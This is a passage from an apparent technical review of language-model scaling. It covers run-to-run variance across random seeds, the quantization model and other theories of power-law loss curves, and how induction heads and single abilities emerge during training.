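The most thorough study of how chance affects training predates most of this work and used image classifiers. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best runs got more than 95%.

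Jordan then tested whether the lucky networks were really better by splitting the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage hardly carried over to new images. The errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks correctly classified one image and 60.7% another. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Independent errors on all 10,000 images would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the actual 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs. The estimate for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was 0.034.

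By the variance formula, Jordan's numbers imply an average correlation between images of about 0.000005. With 10,000 images, the variance peculiar to individual images is then about twenty times the shared variance. The two would be equal with about 200,000 images, and with many more than that, nearly all the remaining variance would be shared.

Short or unstable training made runs differ much more. When Jordan cut the CIFAR-10 networks' training from 64 passes through the data to 4, the standard deviation on unlimited images rose from 0.033 points to 0.52. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. The standard deviation was also larger when the test images differed in kind from the training images. It was 0.257 points for networks trained on photographs and tested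 on sketches. These exceptions matter for language models because many downstream tasks look quite unlike ordinary pretraining text.

Researchers have repeated training far fewer times when measuring the loss of language models. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their 50-million-parameter model with five seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of training text. *SPICE* quotes results from Cagnasso and colleagues (2026), who used four seeds for each of several ways of training a 134-million-parameter model.

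| Study | What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Initial parameters and data order | 0.0027 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | The sample of training text | 0.0002 to 0.003 |
| Cagnasso and colleagues, as quoted in *SPICE* | Seed | At most 0.011 |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb data | Seed | About 0.002 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 data | Seed | About 0.01 |

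Standard deviations from three to seven runs are imprecise. With five runs, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to almost 3 times the estimate. Ajroldi and colleagues also found up to three times as much variation with higher learning rates or smaller batches (a batch is the text a model processes between parameter updates). Still, all the figures are small compared with the changes that scaling laws describe, such as the assumed difference of 0.39 nats between the largest fitted Delphi run and the target.

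Measurements of the variation between seeds also help to explain Delphi's forecast errors. The average miss of 0.018 nats is several times the typical variation between seeds, so most of it probably came from the fitted curve rather than luck in training. The miss on the largest run, about 0.004 nats, is about what luck alone could produce, so no method could reliably do much better. This comparison assumes that large models vary about as much between seeds as small ones, which nobody seems to have tested at Delphi's largest size.

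Ajroldi and colleagues subtracted the sampling error of the validation text from their result to isolate the effect of the seed. Strictly, they should have subtracted less, because all five models were tested on the same text and so shared most of that error. The subtraction only lowers the estimate from 0.0027 to 0.00267, so this hardly matters.

The variation that remains in the loss after averaging is almost entirely shared across tokens. Suppose the loss on a given token typically varies by 0.5 nats between runs. If tokens varied independently, the average over 838 million of them would vary by about 0.00002 nats, but the measured figure is about 150 times as large. A correlation of 0.00003 between tokens would explain the difference. It could arise because one run is slightly better than another at everything, or because tokens that need the same skill improve together. For example,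 the result would be the same if every token depended on just one of about 34,000 equally common skills, and each run's performance varied independently from skill to skill. The measurement does not distinguish between these explanations.

Task scores vary more between runs, even when the test has many questions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained the same model with three seeds. Its average scores over a set of downstream tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points. The range was 1.6 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, so if chance affected each pair independently, the standard deviation would be at most 0.2 points. The seeds must have affected many pairs at once, probably because many of them depend on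 the same grammatical knowledge.

A stable score can also hide a lot of variation in individual answers. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the small Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of fifty runs including the originals. With two exceptions, runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy. But different runs' answers to the same multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone could therefore forecast a model's accuracy well and still be unable to say which questions it would get right. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, similarly note that two classifier networks with the same accuracy can have learned quite different functions.

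Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, and the scores varied a lot between seeds. They suggest that this is because the tests are small and unreliable, and that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores do. This explanation is plausible but untested. Jordan's method could help test it, because it separates the variation caused by having few questions from the variation that would remain with unlimited questions.

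Developers can use the last few checkpoints of a single training run to tell which tasks are likely to be noisy, without repeating the training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten more with different data orders. Tasks whose scores varied a lot between these runs were mostly the same ones whose scores varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Across tasks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from initial parameters and 86% of those from data order.

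Their forecasts also show that combining tasks does not always help. They used models of up to one billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion, and measured each miss as a percentage of the actual score:

| Task or average | Miss |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA (questions about social situations) | 0.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6% |
| Average of four programming tasks | 29.5% |
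| GSM8K (mathematics) | 38.6% |
| Average of six mathematics tasks | 46.0% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 2.3% |

The average of all 30 tasks was easier to predict than most of the tasks listed here. However, the mathematics average was harder to predict than GSM8K, and the programming average was harder to predict than HumanEval or MBPP. This is probably because tasks of the same kind depend on overlapping skills, which small models lack, so the forecasts for them go wrong together.

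Adding questions can even make a test worse. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how far apart different models score with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. The best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole test. Their scores also correctly predicted which of two sets of training data would produce the better large model 2.6 percentage points more often. The variance formula assumes every question is equally noisy and equally informative, but some of MMLU's subjects contain many questions with wrong answer keys. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions have errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

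The largest shared variation comes from training runs that go wrong. The two exceptions in *PolyPythias* were models with 410 million parameters. Their training loss suddenly spiked, and their accuracy dropped on several tasks at once. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify these runs as failures from statistics of the models' parameters. But the method needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, and stopping a run that late would save little compute.

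Such failures can affect the loss as badly as any task. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately added noise to the training text. In one set of four runs that differed only in their seeds, two diverged, meaning that the loss rose by more than 0.5 nats above its lowest point and stayed there for at least 600 steps. The researchers counted the other two as stable, although the loss of one jumped before quickly recovering. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, as it does for the runs that Zhao and colleagues saw split into two groups. With clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size tested. With noisy text, larger models diverged more often than smaller ones, so a forecaster who had seen only small, stable runs would have underestimated the risk.

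## Why does the average follow a simple curve, and not merely a quiet one?

A curve with little noise can still be hard to extrapolate. Suppose two artificial languages each have 10,000 skills, and models learn the skills one at a time. In the first language, all skills are equally common. Each new skill removes a ten-thousandth of the reducible loss, so the loss falls in a straight line until the skills run out, then stops. In the second, a few skills are very common and most are rare, so the loss falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. In both languages, random variation in when models learn particular skills would largely average out. But in the first, a forecaster who had seen only models with up to 5,000 skills would have a nearly noiseless curve and no way to tell from it when the loss would stop falling.

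### The quantization model

The best-known explanation of the curve's shape comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, so that a larger model simply gets further down the same list. Finally, they assume that the share of tokens that need a skill falls as a power of its rank k on the list:

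p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

The exponent a is a positive number, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that having a skill lowers the loss by c nats on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n skills still pays c on every token that needs a later one. Its reducible loss is therefore c times the sum of the remaining shares, which an integral approximates well:

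reducible loss = c (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ [c / ζ(a+1)] ∫ k^−(a+1) dk from n to ∞ = c n^−a / [a ζ(a+1)]

If the frequencies of skills follow a power law, the reducible loss also follows one, with an exponent, a, that is smaller by one. If a is 0.3, learning ten times as many skills halves the reducible loss, whether a model goes from 100 skills to 1,000 or from a million to ten million. A forecaster can therefore measure a on small models and use it to extrapolate the loss of large ones, as long as the frequencies of the rarer skills continue the same pattern.

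The result doesn't depend on every skill reducing the loss by the same amount. If a model is worse at rare tokens to begin with, learning a rare skill reduces the loss more on the tokens where it applies. Michaud and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to n^−a log n, which bends the curve only slightly.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−a. If a model must also see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, then the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.3, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but about twenty times the data, because the last skills are about twenty times rarer.

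The model therefore predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with size. Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to test this conclusively, though the original Chinchilla exponents slightly favoured the prediction. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a size exponent of 0.348, from which the model predicts a data exponent of about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. Individual exponents are uncertain, but this mismatch counts against the simplest version of the model.

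The skill model also simplifies by treating size and data as separate limits on the number of skills, whereas in practice more of one can partly make up for less of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the skill model to training that repeats a limited amount of text. Repeating text supplies no new rare skills, so the number a language model learns depends jointly on its size and on how much distinct text it has. This would explain why a larger model helps less when text is scarce. The skill model motivates the resulting formula but doesn't fully determine it, because many smooth curves connect the size limit to the data limit.

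A numerical example shows how the average loss can fall smoothly while single abilities appear abruptly. With a = 0.3 and c = 2 nats, about one token in 31,000 needs skill number 1,000. When a model learns that skill, its loss on those tokens drops by 2 nats, and it goes from failing to passing a test that depends on this skill alone. But the average loss falls by only 0.00006 nats, out of a reducible loss of about 0.21 nats. In general, learning skill n removes a fraction a/n of the reducible loss, which is 0.03% here.

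### Skills that arrive early or late

This derivation involves no luck, because it assumes every model learns the same skills in the same order. The calculation in this subsection adds luck and is not from Michaud and colleagues' paper.

Suppose each skill's learning point shifts randomly and independently of the others, with standard deviation d on a natural-log scale. With d = 0.5, a typical shift multiplies or divides the learning point by about 1.65. A skill that would normally be the 1,000th learned is then typically learned when an average model has between about 600 and 1,650 skills.

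Consider a model at the point where it would normally have n skills. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance that it lacks skill k is q_k = Φ(ln(k/n)/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Whether it has the skill or not contributes a variance of (c p_k)² q_k (1 − q_k) to the loss. Much more common skills are present in nearly every run and much rarer ones in almost none, so only skills with ranks near n contribute much. If we treat all of these as being as common as skill n, the q_k (1 − q_k) terms add up to nd/√π, or about 0.56nd. The standard deviation of the loss is then c p_n √(0.56nd). Dividing by the reducible loss, which equals c p_n n/a, gives:

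relative scatter of the reducible loss ≈ a √(0.56 d / n)

For a = 0.3, d = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.5%. The exact figure is 0.57%, because the more common of the skills in doubt count for more. If the skills instead all arrive late or early by 0.5, the reducible loss rises or falls by about 15%, regardless of the number of skills.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss removed by one more skill | Scatter if skills shift independently | Change if all skills shift together |
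|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.16% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003% | 0.016% | 15% |

A test of a single skill does not benefit from averaging. At the point where runs typically learn the skill, half of them would still fail the test.

Independent shifts also don't change the exponent. They raise the expected reducible loss by about 1% at every scale, which moves the curve up without bending it. Even a shared shift doesn't make a forecast less accurate if it is the same for every model in the family, since a forecaster would measure it in the small models. But a shared shift that changes with scale can make the forecast wrong, for instance if the developer tuned the small models well and the large one badly.

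Measurements of variation between seeds suggest that skills rarely shift together by much. Ajroldi and colleagues' five small models differed in loss by about 0.0027 nats. If their reducible loss was about 2 nats, roughly what the corrected Chinchilla curve gives for models of that size at 20 training tokens per parameter, they differed by 0.13% of that loss. With a = 0.3, a shared shift of less than half a percent would explain the whole difference.

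One source of luck is how often examples of a skill happen to turn up in the training text. In Marcus Hutter's 2021 theory, which Michaud and colleagues describe as the closest forerunner of theirs, a model learns a feature the first time it occurs. The average curve is again a power law, but a noisy one. Chance typically changes the amount of text needed to learn a skill by more than a factor of three if one example is enough, but by only about 10% if the skill takes 100 examples. The two theories have the same power law of frequencies and so produce the same kind of curve, but the number of examples a skill needs affects how noisy the curve is.

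### Networks trained on artificial skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on puzzles designed to satisfy its main assumption. In each puzzle, a network receives 100 random bits and must compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. Each of the 500 puzzles used its own three bits, and the puzzles' frequencies fell as a power of rank with a = 0.4. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, but the average over all puzzles fell as a power law in network size, data and training steps.

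The theory predicted the exponents only roughly. It gives 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was about 0.45, partly because rare puzzles took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. The experiment shows that many abrupt steps can add up to a power law, but not that they do so in language models.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both the abrupt steps and the smooth curve from a single set of equations. In their simplified network, the strength of a skill is the product of two numbers, one in each layer, and each number grows faster when the other is larger. Starting from almost nothing, the strength therefore grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off once the skill is complete. If r_k is the fraction of skill k that the network has learned by time T, the solution is:

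r_k(T) = 1 / [1 + (1/r_0 − 1) e^(−g p_k T)]

Here r_0 is the small fraction present at the start, and g is a constant that combines the learning rate and similar settings. Since p_k multiplies T, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Summing the remaining loss over all skills gives a power law in training time with the same exponent, a/(a+1), as in the quantization model.

Nam and colleagues then used the equations to forecast single skills. They adjusted one constant to match an ordinary two-layer network learning one puzzle, then predicted when such a network would learn each of five puzzles of different frequencies. With their frequencies (a = 0.6), the fifth puzzle should take about 13 times as long to learn as the first. The predictions matched the networks' learning curves well for training time, and similar calculations worked for the amount of data and network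 size. A sudden ability can therefore sometimes be predicted. But the researchers knew every skill's frequency, all the skills were equally difficult, and none depended on another.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) relaxed the last two conditions in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. They trained a network on 64 unconnected puzzles of different frequencies. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median puzzle. The network generally learned more frequent puzzles first (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). When a puzzle combined two skills, its loss could fall in two steps with a plateau between them.

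The order in which networks learned the puzzles also depended on the training data. Some puzzles built on the answer to a simpler one, and networks usually learned the simpler one first. When Minniti and colleagues made the harder puzzles five times as common as the simpler ones, networks mostly learned the harder ones first, apparently by finding a direct way to solve them. The researchers also obtained power laws from puzzles arranged in hierarchies. The exponents for network size were within 6% of the theory's predictions, but those for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted.

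### Learning times in real text

The drops in single-token losses allowed Wang and colleagues to test the idea on ordinary text without having to say what a skill is. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a fixed validation set:

loss on token i ≈ low_i + drop_i × [1 − σ(λ_i (t − τ_i))], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here t is the amount of training, low_i is the loss after the drop, τ_i is the token's learning time, and λ_i sets how sharp the drop is. The drop can be negative, since some tokens get harder to predict as training goes on. Each token changes the average mainly around its own learning time, so how fast the average loss falls at time t depends mostly on how many tokens have learning times close to t. If that number falls as t^−(m+1), the remaining reducible loss falls as t^−m, by the same sum as in the quantization model.

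To find out whether the timing or the shape of the drops matters more, Wang and colleagues replaced every token's own drop with one average drop and kept only the measured learning times. They then compared the speed at which this reconstructed loss fell with the actual speed. They did this along three axes:

| What varied | Runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
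| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

The reconstruction closely followed the actual loss on all three axes, and learning times roughly followed the power law on each. In further tests with a 19-million-parameter model and different combinations of training text and tokenizer, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the speed.

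One average drop was enough because the drops were alike. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into seven kinds of text, including mathematics, web pages and code. The median drop in each was within 5% of the overall median in size and within 16% in sharpness. The timing of the drops differed. Models learned books, papers and general web text first and code last. They also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need a long stretch of earlier text later than those that need only a few words. Drops early and late in training were about equally long. This does not fit Nam and colleagues' equation, in which a skill that takes ten times as long to arrive also takes ten times as long to complete.

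This is strong evidence about where the curve's shape comes from, but it isn't a forecast, because the learning times came from the same loss curves they were used to reconstruct. If each token's fitted curve is good, the sum of the fits must be good too. The result could still have failed if the drops had varied so much in shape that an average drop gave the wrong answer, or if the learning times had followed some other distribution.

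A test with artificial data comes closer to showing cause and effect. Wang and colleagues trained a network on arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations, using equal numbers of each length. The network learned shorter expressions first. The total loss fell in a nearly straight line and never settled into a clear power law, much as in the first of the two imaginary languages. They then made longer expressions rarer, with frequency inversely proportional to the square of length. The times at which the network learned each length again accounted for the loss, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the loss now followed a power law. Ten lengths would be too few to show one over a wide range.

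Wang and colleagues and Minniti and colleagues suggest similar explanations for why learning times in real text should follow a power law, based on the way language combines small patterns into larger ones. Each level of combination has many more patterns than the one below, but each pattern is much rarer. If each level has ten times as many patterns, and each is twenty times rarer, then every tenfold increase in frequency rank makes patterns twenty times rarer, so frequency falls as rank to the power −1.3. This gives a = 0.3 without assuming a power law. The argument is plausible, but it needs the two rates to stay in proportion over many levels, and nobody has counted the patterns to check this.

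Michaud and colleagues tried to count skills in a real model. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. They then grouped tokens for which these changes were similar, assuming that such tokens use the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. A group's size fell roughly as its size rank to the power −1.24, whereas the exponent implied by the Pythia models' loss curve was −1.08.

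They considered this within the margin of error, which they put at 0.2 or more. But when they applied the method to their own puzzles, where the true value was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The expected value is doubtful too, because it comes from a size exponent of 0.083. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives a much higher exponent, 0.348, probably because the lower figure doesn't account for irreducible loss. The higher exponent would imply −1.35, which is also within the margin, so the count is not precise enough to show whether the curve is steep or shallow.

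### Tokens that improve at many scales

In the simplest version of the quantization model, predicting each token requires one skill. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across seven sizes of Pythia model. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it dropped at several. They call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. If skills exist, predicting a polygenic token requires several of them, and each lowers the loss a little.

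The derivation still works for polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills, if the reductions in loss from those skills add up. The average loss is then still a sum over skills, each weighted by how often it helps and by how much. But these tokens make the theory harder to test, because a loss that falls in dozens of small steps looks the same as one that falls gradually. Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also found that losses on individual tokens do not split into a high group and a low group, which they would if each token were either solved or unsolved.

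This conflicts less than it seems to with Wang and colleagues' finding of one main drop per token. They fitted a curve that allows only one drop, and describe it as a way to find the main event in a noisy record. Smaller steps before or after that drop would count as noise.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the steps within a single token's loss. During training, a model's parameters move in many directions at once, and the change in loss is roughly the sum of the changes due to each direction. They picked out directions to which the loss is especially sensitive, tracked each token's loss along each one, and grouped tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction.

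They tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds, tens and units, but did not reveal the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When they grouped tokens by direction, the figure rose to 97%. Of these groups, 36% had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. Some of the improvement may come from picking the best group out of a larger number.

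In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, many groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues see this as support for a conjecture by Neel Nanda and colleagues that "phase transitions are everywhere", meaning that networks learn through abrupt changes even when their overall loss is smooth. They have not tested the method on large models, where the calculations and frequent checkpoints would take a lot of computing resources.

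### Power laws without skills

Other theories produce the same kind of curve without assuming skills. One family treats what a network has to learn as a sum of components, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. If the strengths of the components fall as a power law, and a larger network captures more of the strong ones, then the total strength of those it misses also falls as a power law as the network grows. The quantization model uses the same sum, but here a network can learn each component gradually, and a component need not be anything a person would call an ability.

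Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) worked this out exactly for a simplified network in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. The network's random features extend the power law in the data, so the loss follows a power law too. The loss stops falling where the power law in the data ends. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues similarly linked scaling exponents to the strengths of such components in 2021. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) tries to unify the theories based on components with those based on skills.

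Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurable properties of text. One is how much it helps to see more of the preceding text. The best possible loss for a predictor that sees only the last n tokens falls towards its limit as n^−γ. The other is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, which they describe as n^−β. In a training text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent connections of a size of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect a real connection only if n^−β is larger than this, which limits the useful context to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Putting this length into the first formula gives:

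reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

γ is 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. If β were 1, four times as much text would double the useful context, which would remove about 20% of the reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for TinyStories and for a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained models on portions of each. They predicted the slopes of the loss curves without adjusting any constant to fit them. The predictions closely matched the actual curves, especially for models that could use long contexts.

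This is a more demanding test than most theories of scaling have passed. The quantization model, for example, takes its exponent from the loss curve it is meant to explain. But there are too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of a model trained on the largest portion of text. The theory also covers only the effect of more data, and assumes that models quickly learn to make good use of any context they can use at all.

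In the theory, as in the account based on skills, different parts of the loss fall at different times. Each context length becomes useful only after a certain amount of training text, and longer contexts become useful later. Wang and colleagues saw the same order in their tokens. Both accounts can be right if longer useful contexts make many late skills learnable.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report a result in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that is harder to reconcile with nearly all of these theories. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and trained small language models to predict the next point. They chose the links at random, so all points were about equally common and nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. When fitted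 to the effect of data, an exponential curve had about 24 times the average squared error of a power law.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no clear power law when all difficulties were equally common. The results probably differ because partial knowledge counts differently in the two tasks. An arithmetic answer is right or wrong, but a model of random walks estimates probabilities, and its estimates improve a little with every example. Barkeshli and colleagues show that counting how often each step occurs gives an error that falls as 1/D. A power law in the loss can therefore come from gradual progress on every item as well as from learning items one after another, and we can't tell which from a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The exponents may help distinguish them, since 0.75 is steeper than the exponent of about 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured for small models trained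 on real text.

The choice between these theories matters less for forecasting the loss than for forecasting single abilities. In all of them except the last, the curve continues only as far as some regularity in the text does, and we can't tell from small models where it ends. For single abilities, the theories lead to different forecasts, because scores on a test of one skill will jump if skills are discrete and may rise gradually if they aren't.

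### How to tell the accounts apart

Michaud and colleagues propose training several models of each size with different seeds. If the average loss on a token falls gradually with model size but the token depends on a discrete skill, individual models near the transition should form two groups, one with high loss and one with low loss, and only the share in each group should change gradually. If learning is gradual, every model near the transition should have an intermediate loss. Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues found two groups for the abilities they studied, but both chose abilities already known or suspected to appear abruptly. A fair test would use a random sample of tokens, including many that look polygenic.

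Methods that split a token's loss into steps also need a control, because a method with enough directions to choose from might find abrupt changes in almost anything. One could apply Kangaslahti and colleagues' method to a model trained on Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks, where much of the learning should be gradual improvement in the model's estimates. If the method found as many breakthroughs there as in Wikipedia text, such breakthroughs would be weak evidence for skills.

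A third test is to change the training data. Wang and colleagues showed that this can shift when a network learns particular examples. In their arithmetic task, they paused training at three points and raised the share of examples that the network was about to learn. The network then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast as with the original mix. Loss on the examples dropped earlier but no more sharply. With real text, a similar change made the loss fall 11% faster. A theory with gradual components would also predict faster learning from better-chosen examples, so these results don't settle the question. A sharper test would compare two sets of text with the same γ and β but different frequencies of particular skills. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts the same exponent for both, whereas the quantization model predicts different ones.

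## Why does a single ability arrive at a point that is hard to foresee?

Researchers know in some detail what changes inside a model when it gains one simple ability, repeating a sequence that appeared earlier in a text. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name "Zorvane", which the model processes as two tokens, "Zor" and "vane". When "Zor" appears again a page later, a model with this ability gives "vane" a high probability, even though the name never occurred in its training text.

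### How a model repeats a sequence

Language models use components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights sum to 1, and the head brings information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. Each layer of a model has several heads and works on the output of the layer before it.

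Repeating "Zorvane" takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At "vane", it adds the information that the token before was "Zor".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, gives most of its weight to positions whose added information matches the current token. At the second "Zor", this is the position of "vane", and the head raises the probability that "vane" comes next.

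Without a previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match, so a model with one layer normally cannot do this.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how induction heads form during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became sharply better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump. When the researchers changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and the change came earlier in deeper models.

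An abrupt arrival can still be easy to forecast. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the training step at which induction heads start to form:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each batch, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the sequence length reduces it by 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Repeating six of the configurations with three seeds each hardly changed the timing.

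Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.986, but they covered such a wide range of settings that a single prediction can still be far off. For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 390 steps. In public checkpoints of five Pythia models, Howe found almost no induction at step 512 and a fully formed ability by about step 1,000. The prediction was therefore too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, though part of the gap may be because the formula predicts when the ability starts to rise.

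Other influences on the timing can have opposing effects. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that doubling the length of the text makes an induction head take about four times as long to emerge. Aoyama and colleagues, however, found that longer sequences made it emerge sooner. They suggest that in ordinary text, longer sequences make the right position harder to find but also contain more repetitions and give the model more tokens per step.

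The text a model processes just before the jump seems to matter little. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly across training, even though the heads strengthened abruptly. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step stretch of the rise. This looks more like steady accumulation up to a threshold than a response to a few decisive examples.

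### Ten runs of the same model

Induction heads may be unusually easy to forecast, because repeated sequences are common in ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues studied several abilities in the Pythia models, including some that appear much later than induction heads. They used ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, so they could see how much the timing depended on chance.

They tested one prompt at a time. For the copying task, the prompt was a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit. They counted a run as having the ability if, at the end of training, the correct digit was the most probable next token. They then searched the run's 154 checkpoints for the earliest one where this was true, and placed the point of emergence halfway between it and the checkpoint before. The search relies on a model keeping the ability once it has it, which they checked.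 For most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the estimate is accurate to within about 500 steps out of 143,000.

Runs of the same size learned to copy at widely different points in training, but larger models learned earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6. Even small models learned early to repeat a word, which fits what Aoyama and colleagues found. It was harder to work out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them received something, and runs often lacked this ability even at about 124 million parameters.

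Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without an ability to the first one with it. They ran the earlier model on the prompt, but replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later model. They tried this for every head, then replaced the 16 that helped most all at once. The earlier model then gave the correct token most of the probability that the later model gave it. In the copying task, one of these heads had become a previous-token head and another a copying head. Both had previously spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. The earlier model could evidently already do most of the remaining computation, and mainly lacked the right attention weights.

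Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because replacing them improved the answer to that prompt, so the experiment can't show that the same heads carry out the ability in general. A further test partly supports that idea. In seven of the largest models, they compared the top 16 heads for different strings of digits. The average overlap was 23%, against 5% for heads chosen at random, though in one run it was barely above chance. The same model also learned to copy different strings at different times. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once, but learn when to copy separately for different prompts. If so, even "copying" is a group of narrower abilities that a model can learn at different times.

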